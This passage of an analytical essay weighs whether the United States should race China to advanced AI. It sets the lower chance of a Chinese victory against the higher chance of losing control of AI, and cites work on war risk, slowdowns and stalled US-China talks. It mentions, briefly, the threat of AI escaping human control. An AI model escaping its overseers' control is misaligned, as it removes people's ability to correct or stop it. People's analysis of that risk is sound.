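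The comparison depends on how much racing lowers the chance of a Chinese victory and how much it raises the chance of losing control of AI, two quantities that people often leave out. Suppose, for illustration, that racing makes a Chinese victory ten percentage points less likely and a loss of control five points more likely. Racing is then worthwhile only if a Chinese victory would be at least half as bad as losing control. If racing made a Chinese victory only two points less likely, that victory would have to be at least two and a half times as bad as losing control. ChinaTalk's figures suggest that a short slowdown would change the chance of a Chinese victory only slightly, which makes the case for racing much weaker.

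Rendall and colleagues list three dangers of a race: America might lose it, fear of being overtaken might start a war, and people might lose control of the AI. A country that expects its rival to become unbeatable has a reason to attack first, even if that expectation is wrong. Two of the three researchers also wrote the earlier *Against racing to AGI* (2025), so the two papers are not independent. But the point about control is hard for supporters of racing to answer, because AI strong enough to overturn the balance of power would also be the hardest for a hurried lab to control. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, asks why we should assume that the United States would still control it.

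It is also unclear whether coming first would be decisive. Rendall and colleagues cite the political scientist James Fearon, who thinks even superintelligence would struggle to overcome the countermeasures that protect nuclear weapons. They also cite others who expect spies to make any advantage short-lived. Gwern, in *'Winning' AI Arms Races*, asks what America would do with a lead of a year or two after reaching AGI. China would catch up if America did nothing, but using the time to disarm China might cause the war that people hoped to avoid by winning. Supporters of racing rarely say which course they have in mind.

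These objections are strongest against a race with no limits. Bauschard, a critic of Amodei, accepts that America can't just stop while China continues, and a permanent halt would eventually let Chinese labs pass, even with no one ahead to follow. An agreement would allow a longer slowdown, but it looked remote in 2026. Before Trump met Xi that September, experts interviewed for *Trump, Xi are unlikely to agree to AI slowdown at meeting* (Forlini, 2026) doubted that the two would reach one, and Common Dreams reports that the talks were mainly about trade and resources. Without an agreement, America can still go at half speed for about a year with little danger of losing its lead, provided self-improving AI doesn't make these estimates wrong.
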